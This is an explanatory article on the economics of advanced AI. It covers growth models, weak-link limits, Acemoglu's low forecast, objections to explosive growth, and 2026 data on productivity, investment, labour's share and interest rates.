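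In both sectors, the percentage rise in progress is 1.1 times the percentage rise in technology. This number is called the largest eigenvalue of the table. It measures the combined strength of all the links once the sectors advance in the proportions that the feedback produces, which here is two to one. Growth accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

If two sectors would each slow down alone, growth still accelerates when the product of their cross-effects is larger than the product of the amounts by which each sector's effect on itself falls short of 1. Here the first product is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the second is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so growth accelerates. If better software raised hardware progress by only 0.05% instead of 0.2%, the first product would be 0.03, the eigenvalue would fall to 0.93 and growth would slow down. Aghion and colleagues' condition amounts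 to b × c > (1−a) × (1−d), which is the same test with capital and technology as the two sectors.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* gives a 65% chance that the chip design loop could sustain an acceleration by itself and an 80% chance that the chip production loop could. These estimates rise to 75% and 90% when help from the earlier loops is included.

#### The 13% threshold

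The full model needs only three kinds of data to determine whether growth is explosive: labour's share of income, the returns to research in each sector and the share of workers' tasks that AI has taken over. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would make growth explosive, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate.

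This threshold is far below 76%, partly because the 76% includes work that machines already do, but more because the model includes computer hardware, where a given amount of research has produced much larger gains than in the economy as a whole. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to make growth explosive as automating a task in the production of final goods. AI that mainly speeds up chip design could therefore raise growth far more than chip design's share of all jobs suggests.

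Passing the threshold doesn't necessarily make growth fast right away. If the feedback is only just strong enough, the formula could take many decades to reach infinite output. In a simulation with much stronger feedback, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the formula reaches infinite output within six years.

Both results assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between AI's tasks and people's, so a shortage of human work never becomes a hard limit. Davidson and colleagues think such limits matter in reality. With a lower elasticity, crossing a single threshold such as 13% would not be enough to keep growth from slowing. AI would also have to keep taking over new tasks quickly.

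## What could keep economic growth modest even with very capable AI?

Growth could stay modest if the economy still depends on some work that only people can do. Output might then rise much less than explosive-growth models predict, even if AI made everything else almost free. Regulation, scarce resources and slow progress in robotics could also hold growth back, but most of these obstacles would delay explosive growth rather than prevent it.

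### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

Suppose that output Y depends on two equally important kinds of work, a and b, and equals their harmonic mean:

Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI increases *a* tenfold, output rises to about 1.8. If AI makes *a* unlimited, 1/*a* falls to zero and output reaches 2. Even perfect AI for the first kind of work only doubles output, because the amount of the second kind hasn't changed.

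Economists call the second kind a *weak link*. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have access to 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers do calculations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

Prices change too. In the example, people at first spend half their money on each kind of work, but after a rises tenfold, its share of spending falls to 9%. Further improvements in a then affect only a small part of the economy, so growth slows towards the pace of the work that improves least. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

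The limit rises if the people who did the first kind of work switch to the second. That doubles b, and output reaches 4 instead of 2. The result also depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 for the harmonic mean. The table shows output when AI makes half of all work unlimited.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if freed workers do nothing | Output if freed workers switch |
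|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Output can also keep growing if AI keeps taking over more tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers move to the tasks that AI hasn't taken over, halving the share of tasks that people do quadruples output. Growth of 30% a year would require that share to fall by about 12% a year. Most of the gains come late. Cutting the human share from 50% to 49% raises output by 4%, while cutting it from 2% to 1% quadruples it.

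In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to the US economy. Software makes up about 2% of output, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5. They put all cognitive work at a third of output, and making it unlimited would raise output by less than 20% with their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

That calculation assumes the freed office workers stay idle. If they all switched to physical work and did it as well as the people already there, output would rise by nearly half. Over ten years, that gain would add about four percentage points a year to growth, which is high by recent standards but far from explosive.

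The elasticity of 0.3 may be too low. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. But those estimates partly reflect firms automating more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between tasks could be lower.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the next ten years

The best-known low forecast is by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculates that AI will raise productivity, meaning the output from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He gets this figure by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

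| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work exposed to AI | 20% | GPT-4's ratings of job tasks, weighted by wages |
| Share of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Share of all work affected | 4.6% | 20% × 23% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Average of two trials, 40% and 14% |
| Labour's share of total costs | 53.5% | US industry data |
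| Saving in total costs | 14.4% | 27% × 53.5% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 4.6% × 14.4% |

The multiplication is correct, but some of the inputs are weak. The 20% excludes tasks in which AI could do half or less of the activities. The 23% comes from research on systems that interpret images, and Acemoglu applies it to all AI because he had no other source. A general-purpose language model could be much cheaper to deploy.

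The 27% comes from two trials, one of writing with ChatGPT-3.5 and one of a customer service tool. Acemoglu left out a trial in which programmers worked 56% faster with an assistant based on GPT-3, because he thought the task was unusually easy for AI. Including it would raise the result to 0.89%.

He also thinks 0.66% may be too high, since AI would probably save less on tasks with no clear measure of success. If these tasks make up 27% of exposed work and AI saves only a quarter as much on them, the estimate falls to 0.53%. With extra investment, these productivity gains would raise output by 0.93% to 1.16%.

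#### What the estimate leaves out

AI in 2026 is far more capable than the models in those trials. If it could affect half of all work, 80% of that work was worth automating and labour costs fell by half, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 10.7% over ten years. That is 16 times his estimate but still only about 1% a year. Jones and Tonetti cite a recalculation by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that gives 0.7 percentage points a year. So even if the gains from better models are far larger than Acemoglu estimated, growth need not be explosive.

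Leaving out research is a bigger problem. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that even a mild change, such as more fields using compute-heavy methods, could double productivity growth. Acemoglu left a transformation of science out of his estimate because he thought it unlikely within ten years. He conceded in Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024) that such a transformation, or much better models, could prove him wrong. His estimate was still about 0.55% in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026). Ignoring research is harder to defend now that AI solves famous maths problems and speeds up its own development, although neither automatically makes builders or nurses more productive.

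The calculation also omits useful new goods and kinds of work. Acemoglu agrees that these could raise productivity further, but warns that some new products do harm. In one study, students wanted an average of $53 a month to give up TikTok or Instagram, but would have paid $19 a month for everyone they knew, including themselves, to stop using it. More products like these could raise measured output while making people worse off.

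Finally, Acemoglu assumes that capital's share of income stays at 43%. He converts the productivity gain into an output gain by dividing it by one minus that share, which multiplies it by 1.75. If AI and robots did nearly all work and capital's share rose to 95%, the same formula would multiply it by 20. His result is a reasonable estimate for the AI of 2023, but not an upper limit for very capable AI.

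### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine reasons why AI that can replace most human labour might not produce growth of 30% a year. They judge each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent such growth. The table's last column gives the most plausible effect of each reason if it holds.

| Objection | Would it prevent explosive growth? | Most plausible effect |
|---|---|---|
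| Regulation | Unlikely | Delay, unless nearly all large economies take part |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Unlikely | Slower growth, or an end to it after a long boom |
| Slow automation, especially of physical work | Unlikely | Delay |
| AI too unreliable to work unsupervised | Unlikely | Delay, or prevention if supervision stays essential |
| Statistics that miss the growth | Unlikely | Real growth that the figures don't show |
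| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | Slower acceleration |
| Preference for human service | Very unlikely | A boom followed by slow growth |
| No acceleration from earlier inventions | Very unlikely | None by itself |
| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely | An eventual end to growth |

If each of the nine objections had an independent 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that at least one did so would be 61%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true figure is lower because the obstacles are linked, since AI that is good enough at solving problems to get around one can probably get around others. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50% if AI that can do most or all human work arrives, and consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. Both figures are judgements rather than results from a model.

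#### Regulation

Governments could restrict large training runs, forbid AI to do certain jobs or limit the data companies can use. Stopping explosive growth this way would take lasting cooperation between countries that could each gain a lot by defecting. Suppose countries with a fifth of world output allow AI and grow by 50% a year, while the rest grow by 3%. World growth would pass 30% within five years, because the fast-growing countries would soon produce most of the world's output. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning exports of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints.

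Enforcement also gets harder as better algorithms reduce the computing power that AI needs. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it. Rules that require humans to do essential jobs, such as judging cases or treating patients, could have a larger effect if most countries kept them, because those jobs would become permanent weak links.

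#### Land, energy and construction

Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If built-up land had to expand in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year could continue for about 16 years before all habitable land was built up. Energy could support that growth for longer. Trammell and Korinek calculate that people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight. Even with no gains in efficiency, output could grow by 30% a year for more than 30 years before energy use matched that supply.

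These limits come too late to prevent explosive growth, but a scarce resource can slow growth before it runs out. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to natural resources, which they put at just under 5%. If technology improves by 1% a year, the economy grows by 20% a year when that share is 5% and by 5% a year when it is 20%. If nothing could replace the scarce resource, its share would keep rising and growth would eventually slow a lot.

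It is less clear how fast people and machines could build power stations and factories. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year and occasionally reached 15%. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at 30% a year, though AI would help with the designing and building.

#### Robots

AI may be able to do office work decades before robots can do plumbing or look after the elderly. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold, growth would average 30% a year if the process took 35 years, but only 12% if it took 80.

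Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition. They think AI that can do everything could plausibly need up to ten billion times as much training compute as AI that noticeably affects the economy. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, that increase would take just under ten years. That estimate assumes that more compute and better algorithms are enough to solve robotics, which may also need a lot of physical data and better hardware.

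Expensive robots would only delay explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines can do every job at some price, rising wages eventually make them worth buying. But the delay could be very long. If a robot costs ten times as much as a worker and wages rise by 2% a year, the robot takes 116 years to become competitive. If its price also falls by 5% a year, it takes 32 years.

#### Slow experiments

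Experiments that have to run one after another can slow other research as well as AI research. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which such delays limit how fast technology can progress. Research may also depend on information from ordinary economic activity, such as how products fail in use. If inventions become obsolete faster, companies have less time to recover their development costs, so they may invest less in research.

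Automating research alone might therefore do little for long-run growth. If r is about a third for the whole economy and the population grows by 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run technological progress from 0.33% to only 0.5% a year. There could still be a burst of progress first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers.

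Slow experiments matter much less if AI also automates production, since the economy can then grow quickly without faster technological progress.

#### A preference for people

People may always want humans as nannies, priests, athletes or performers, even if machines could do these jobs better. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise if AI did everything else and the freed workers moved into these jobs.

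| Share of tasks kept for people | Elasticity of 0.71 | Elasticity of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000-fold | 89-fold |
| 10% | 3,200-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 128-fold | 8-fold |

They consider 5% to 10% realistic, but that range is a guess. In the worst case in the table, output rises eightfold, which would take about eight years at 30% annual growth. If the same rise took 20 years, growth would average 11% a year.

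If people kept preferring humans to AI for some jobs, the economy could still boom, but the boom would eventually end because further growth would depend on how fast humans got better at those jobs. Other things, such as chip production and military power, could still grow explosively.

Measured growth could also be hard to predict if AI created many new products. Leaving out the value of free online content lowered measured US growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. But Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that once new goods are included, theory alone gives little indication of how fast measured output would grow, even under full automation.

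### How soon could the weak links disappear?

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation and research speed each other up. In their slower scenario, machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

Yet growth in the same scenario eventually approaches 19% a year if the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking towards zero. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. The two growth paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so decades of modest growth wouldn't show which one the economy was on.

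In the faster scenario, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

These results depend heavily on how fast tasks are automated. At first, the share of tasks that people do shrinks by about 1.7% a year in the slower scenario and 4% in the faster one. For automation alone to produce 30% growth with the same elasticity of 0.3, that share would have to shrink by about 17% a year. The historical figures are also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half what they estimated, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

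*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios it discusses. The forecast is higher mainly because it assumes AI will automate work sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) accepts Jones's argument that AI's effect on growth will start slowly, even if AI continues to progress rapidly.

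The two sides agree more about full automation. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, and growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do every task. History gives good reason to expect weak links to last for decades, but no past technology could learn almost any cognitive job. If AI can do that and robots follow within a few years, automation will be much faster than it has been in the past.

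Even if weak links keep growth modest, AI could still do great damage. Jones notes that breaking one essential link can badly harm everything that depends on it. An AI that was superhuman only at software might add little to output, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system.

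## What do economic data and forecasts show so far?

By late 2026, AI had caused a huge investment boom in the United States, but there was little sign that using AI had made the overall economy grow faster. AI was improving quickly at real paid work, though most firms still used it lightly or not at all.

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This means output rose by about 1.06% in three months, which would add up to 4.3% if the pace lasted a year. The pace often changes. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the annual rate was 4% in the second quarter of 2025, 0.2% in the fourth quarter of that year and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

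Productivity is a better guide to AI's effect, because it leaves out growth from people working more hours. The table uses figures for output per hour outside farming from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
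| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a preliminary estimate of 2.1% productivity growth for the latest year. Even after the revision, growth is only slightly above its average since 1947, though much higher than in the 2010s. The latest quarter's 4.9% growth is the highest since 2020, but one quarter is too short to show a trend.

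The improvement since the 2010s also seems to have begun too early for AI to be the main cause. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that the improvement probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Most of the analysis dates from June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

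### Building data centres and using AI

Building data centres adds to demand immediately, but the boost fades once construction stops growing. Using AI could raise output per hour of work, which is the effect the growth models describe. Strong growth during a building boom is therefore weak evidence for those models.

The AI investment boom is very large. US investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and investment in software at 9.6%, according to the first official estimates, reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US output.

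Most of the equipment comes from abroad, though, and imports don't count towards US output. Furman, an economist, estimates that by the third quarter this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of output. He assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of output for American producers. In his simulation with the Federal Reserve's main economic model, output was also about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom, or 0.6% higher if the accompanying rise in stock prices is included.

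These are total gains since mid-2024, so even the larger one adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has a much higher estimate. He thinks AI-related investment added about 1.3 points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That figure would be hard to reach after subtracting imports. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as investment in computers and software added. He leaves out data centre construction, which is mostly domestic.

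The boom can also displace other investment. The US economy was already near full employment with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target, so extra demand from AI pushed interest rates up. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Wiseman blames high mortgage rates, while Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centres displaced home building. Both can be right if the boom helped raise mortgage rates.

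Furman deliberately leaves productivity gains from using AI out of his simulation. He believes these gains have begun, but calls the signs debatable and not large.

### Workers' share of income

If AI and robots took over most work, nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of capital. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since 1929, when it was 49.5%.

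The decline began long before generative AI. In BEA's *Shares of gross domestic income*, the share peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and was still 56.6% in 2000. By 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, it had dropped to 51.7%. It has fallen by about another two points in the four years since, less than the three points it fell between 2008 and 2012.

A second official measure of labour's share is at a similar low. BLS estimates that workers received 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming, the smallest share since its series began in 1947. Hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation over the latest year, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. AI may be contributing to the fall, for instance by raising the profits of chip and cloud companies, but a fall in labour's share doesn't show that machines have replaced workers, and total hours worked in these businesses were 0.2% higher than a year earlier.

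### Nordhaus's tests and the Takeoff Tracker

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching *economic singularity*, a point after which improvements in AI and information technology would make growth rise rapidly. He concluded that it was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* follows three of the tests. The table shows its readings from June 2026.

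| Nordhaus's test | Tracker's reading |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Not tracked |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Mild to strong evidence |
| More productivity growth is missing from official statistics | Not tracked |

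The first and last tests are difficult to measure regularly. The lab drops the fourth test because takeoff could raise or lower the ratio of capital to output. Companies might build a lot of equipment before output rose much, but highly productive AI would later need less capital per dollar of output. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example with $15,000 digital workers, the ratio falls from 3.4 to 0.7.

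Of the tracker's 12 indicators, two give strong evidence of takeoff, three give mild evidence and seven are neutral. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of companies' capital that is software and research. Electricity generation is one of the three mild ones. The indicators that measure explosive growth most directly, such as growth in output and productivity, are all neutral.

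Two of the neutral indicators measure how much of a good's price goes to capital, including at every supplier. Suppose a machine sells for $100, of which $40 goes to the maker's workers, $20 to its owners and $40 to suppliers of parts. If the suppliers pay half of their revenue to workers and half to owners, owners receive $40 in total, so capital's share is 40%. At 100%, machines would be making more machines without human labour. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, so there is no sign yet that chip production is becoming self-sustaining.

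"Strong evidence" is weaker than it sounds. For each indicator, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate the values chance could have produced if the indicator's trend had stopped in 2010. A reading counts as mild evidence if it is above 80% of the simulated values and as strong evidence if it is above 95%. Chance alone would therefore make two or three of the 12 indicators count as mild or strong evidence. The method also counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Both indicators rated as strong evidence were already rising before generative AI, so their readings may be little evidence of AI's effect.

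Later data probably wouldn't change the neutral reading for productivity much, because the lab averages each indicator over a year and the latest year's growth in output per hour was close to normal.

### Freelance projects, firms and jobs

Tests on individual projects show much faster change. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

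This is better evidence about paid work than a maths benchmark is, but freelance projects have clearer briefs than many jobs do. Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the projects.

Carollo and colleagues find that firms' use of AI is growing rapidly, but most firms use it little or not at all. Trials have found large savings on particular tasks, including the 14% in customer service and 40% in writing that Acemoglu used in his forecast. These savings raise a firm's overall productivity by much less, because each task is only part of the firm's work.

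The effects on jobs are also small and mixed so far, according to Carollo and colleagues, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Call centres are one of the clearest places to look for an effect, because chatbots can do much of the work. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, or about 2% a year, after more than a decade of growth.

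The timing is consistent with AI causing the decline, but doesn't prove it. The decline began in rich countries, and some jobs may have moved to cheaper ones. The Philippine industry association says its contact centre and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, November 2026). In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Their old jobs could therefore disappear without much effect on total employment.

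### Why ability can run ahead of output

One reason for the gap is that AI may have to become fairly reliable before it saves money. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, and it costs $250 to have AI attempt it and a person check the result. If the AI fails, the client has spent the $250 and still has to pay the freelancer.

| AI's success rate | Average cost of trying AI first |
|---|---|
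| 2.5% | $1,225 |
| 21% | $1,040 |
| 41.3% | $837 |

In this example, using AI saves the client money only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. Raising the success rate from 2.5% to 21% is a large gain in ability but has no economic effect, while the next rise of similar size cuts costs by 16%. Real costs vary by job, so firms will reach the threshold at different times. Making AI's work cheaper to check could matter as much as improving the model.

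Firms also have to reorganise before they get the full benefit. An insurer whose AI can assess a claim in a minute gains little if the claim then waits a week for a manager's approval. The insurer may have to redesign the approval process, connect old databases and train staff. This work takes time and doesn't immediately produce anything customers can buy.

Economists call the resulting pattern the *productivity J-curve*. Suppose a firm with 100 workers normally produces $10 million a year, and five of them spend a year reorganising it around AI. Output falls to $9.5 million, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The next year, everyone returns to their normal work and AI makes them 10% more productive, so output rises to $11 million and measured productivity jumps by 16%. Official statistics don't count the new way of working as output, so they understate the firm's progress in the first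 year and overstate it in the second.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of a few years of ordinary productivity figures. But without evidence that firms are spending a lot on reorganisation, it can be used to explain away any disappointing result. Very fast growth would also still show up in the official figures. If unmeasured reorganisation work rose from nothing to 2% of output within a year, true growth that year would be only about two percentage points higher than the official figure.

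Some of AI's benefits may never appear in the statistics. If someone uses a free chatbot to fix a tax form, the help is valuable but may add nothing to measured output. If they used to pay an accountant for it, measured output may even fall. Nordhaus's sixth test is meant to capture such gains, and the Stanford lab plans to add an indicator for them.

### Forecasts of growth

Forecasts for the next few years are mostly about the investment boom. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports that an early estimate in late November put growth in the fourth quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 2.9%, down from 4.3%.

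Furman's simulations cover three possible paths, again assuming no productivity gains from AI. If data centre spending stays at the level it was due to reach by the end of 2026, output at the end of 2028 will be about 0.45% higher than without the boom. If spending keeps rising by 0.5% of output a year, the gain will be about 0.7%. If the boom ends and AI stocks lose their gains, growth will be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman warns that this is only one model, but all three effects are tiny compared with explosive growth.

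Longer forecasts differ far more because they depend on how much work AI will take over. They range from Acemoglu's total productivity gain of about 0.55% over ten years to Bayesian Investor's growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting productivity gains are likely, but don't estimate their size or timing. Experts who share the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median date of 2050 for AGI have little reason to expect explosive growth in the 2030s, though that survey question was about AI's abilities, not growth.

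### What interest rates imply

*The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, suggests watching stock prices, energy prices and interest rates for early signs of transformative AI, because financial prices depend partly on what investors expect, while official statistics describe the past.

Stock prices already reflect high hopes for AI. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out. But investors could expect these companies to earn enormous profits, partly at the expense of other firms and workers, without expecting the whole economy to grow much faster.

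Long-term interest rates are more closely tied to overall growth, for two reasons. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. Companies that expect very high returns from AI and robots will also pay more to borrow. A standard formula for the first effect is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the interest rate after inflation (here not the returns to research), ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%.

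Investors who are unsure about takeoff would push rates up much less. Suppose they think growth will either stay at 2% for ten years, or stay there for five years and then rise to 30% for the next five. With the same values of ρ and θ, the formula implies these ten-year rates:

| Chance investors give to explosive growth | Ten-year interest rate after inflation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
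| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond is worth most to people if the boom never comes. They would need the money more then, so they accept a fairly low return to be safe.

The Stanford lab tracks the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. In June 2026 it rated the yield neutral, because the yield was high but not clearly outside its historical range. Bond investors as a group therefore probably didn't expect explosive growth within ten years. But the table suggests that a 10% chance of such growth would add less than one percentage point to the yield, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes.

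In 2026, demand from data centre construction was also pushing interest rates up, and inflation made the Federal Reserve less willing to cut them. The building boom could raise rates further even if nobody expected AI to transform the economy.

Expectations about AI could also push interest rates down. Someone who fears losing their job to AI may save more, even if the economy is about to boom. If most of the gains went to a small group of owners, many other people could have reason to save more too. The simple formula leaves this out because it is based on everyone sharing equally in growth.

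People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or who don't expect to be alive, have less reason to save. If either expectation were widespread, the drop in saving would push interest rates up. Ordinary interest rates are therefore evidence against widespread expectations of either explosive growth or extinction.

Bond investors may have underestimated AI progress, as many experts and skilled forecasters have. A few well-informed traders might not be able to correct bond prices, because a bet on interest rates in the 2030s could lose money for years before it paid off. The ten-year yield is also a poor measure of growth that investors expect only after 2036.
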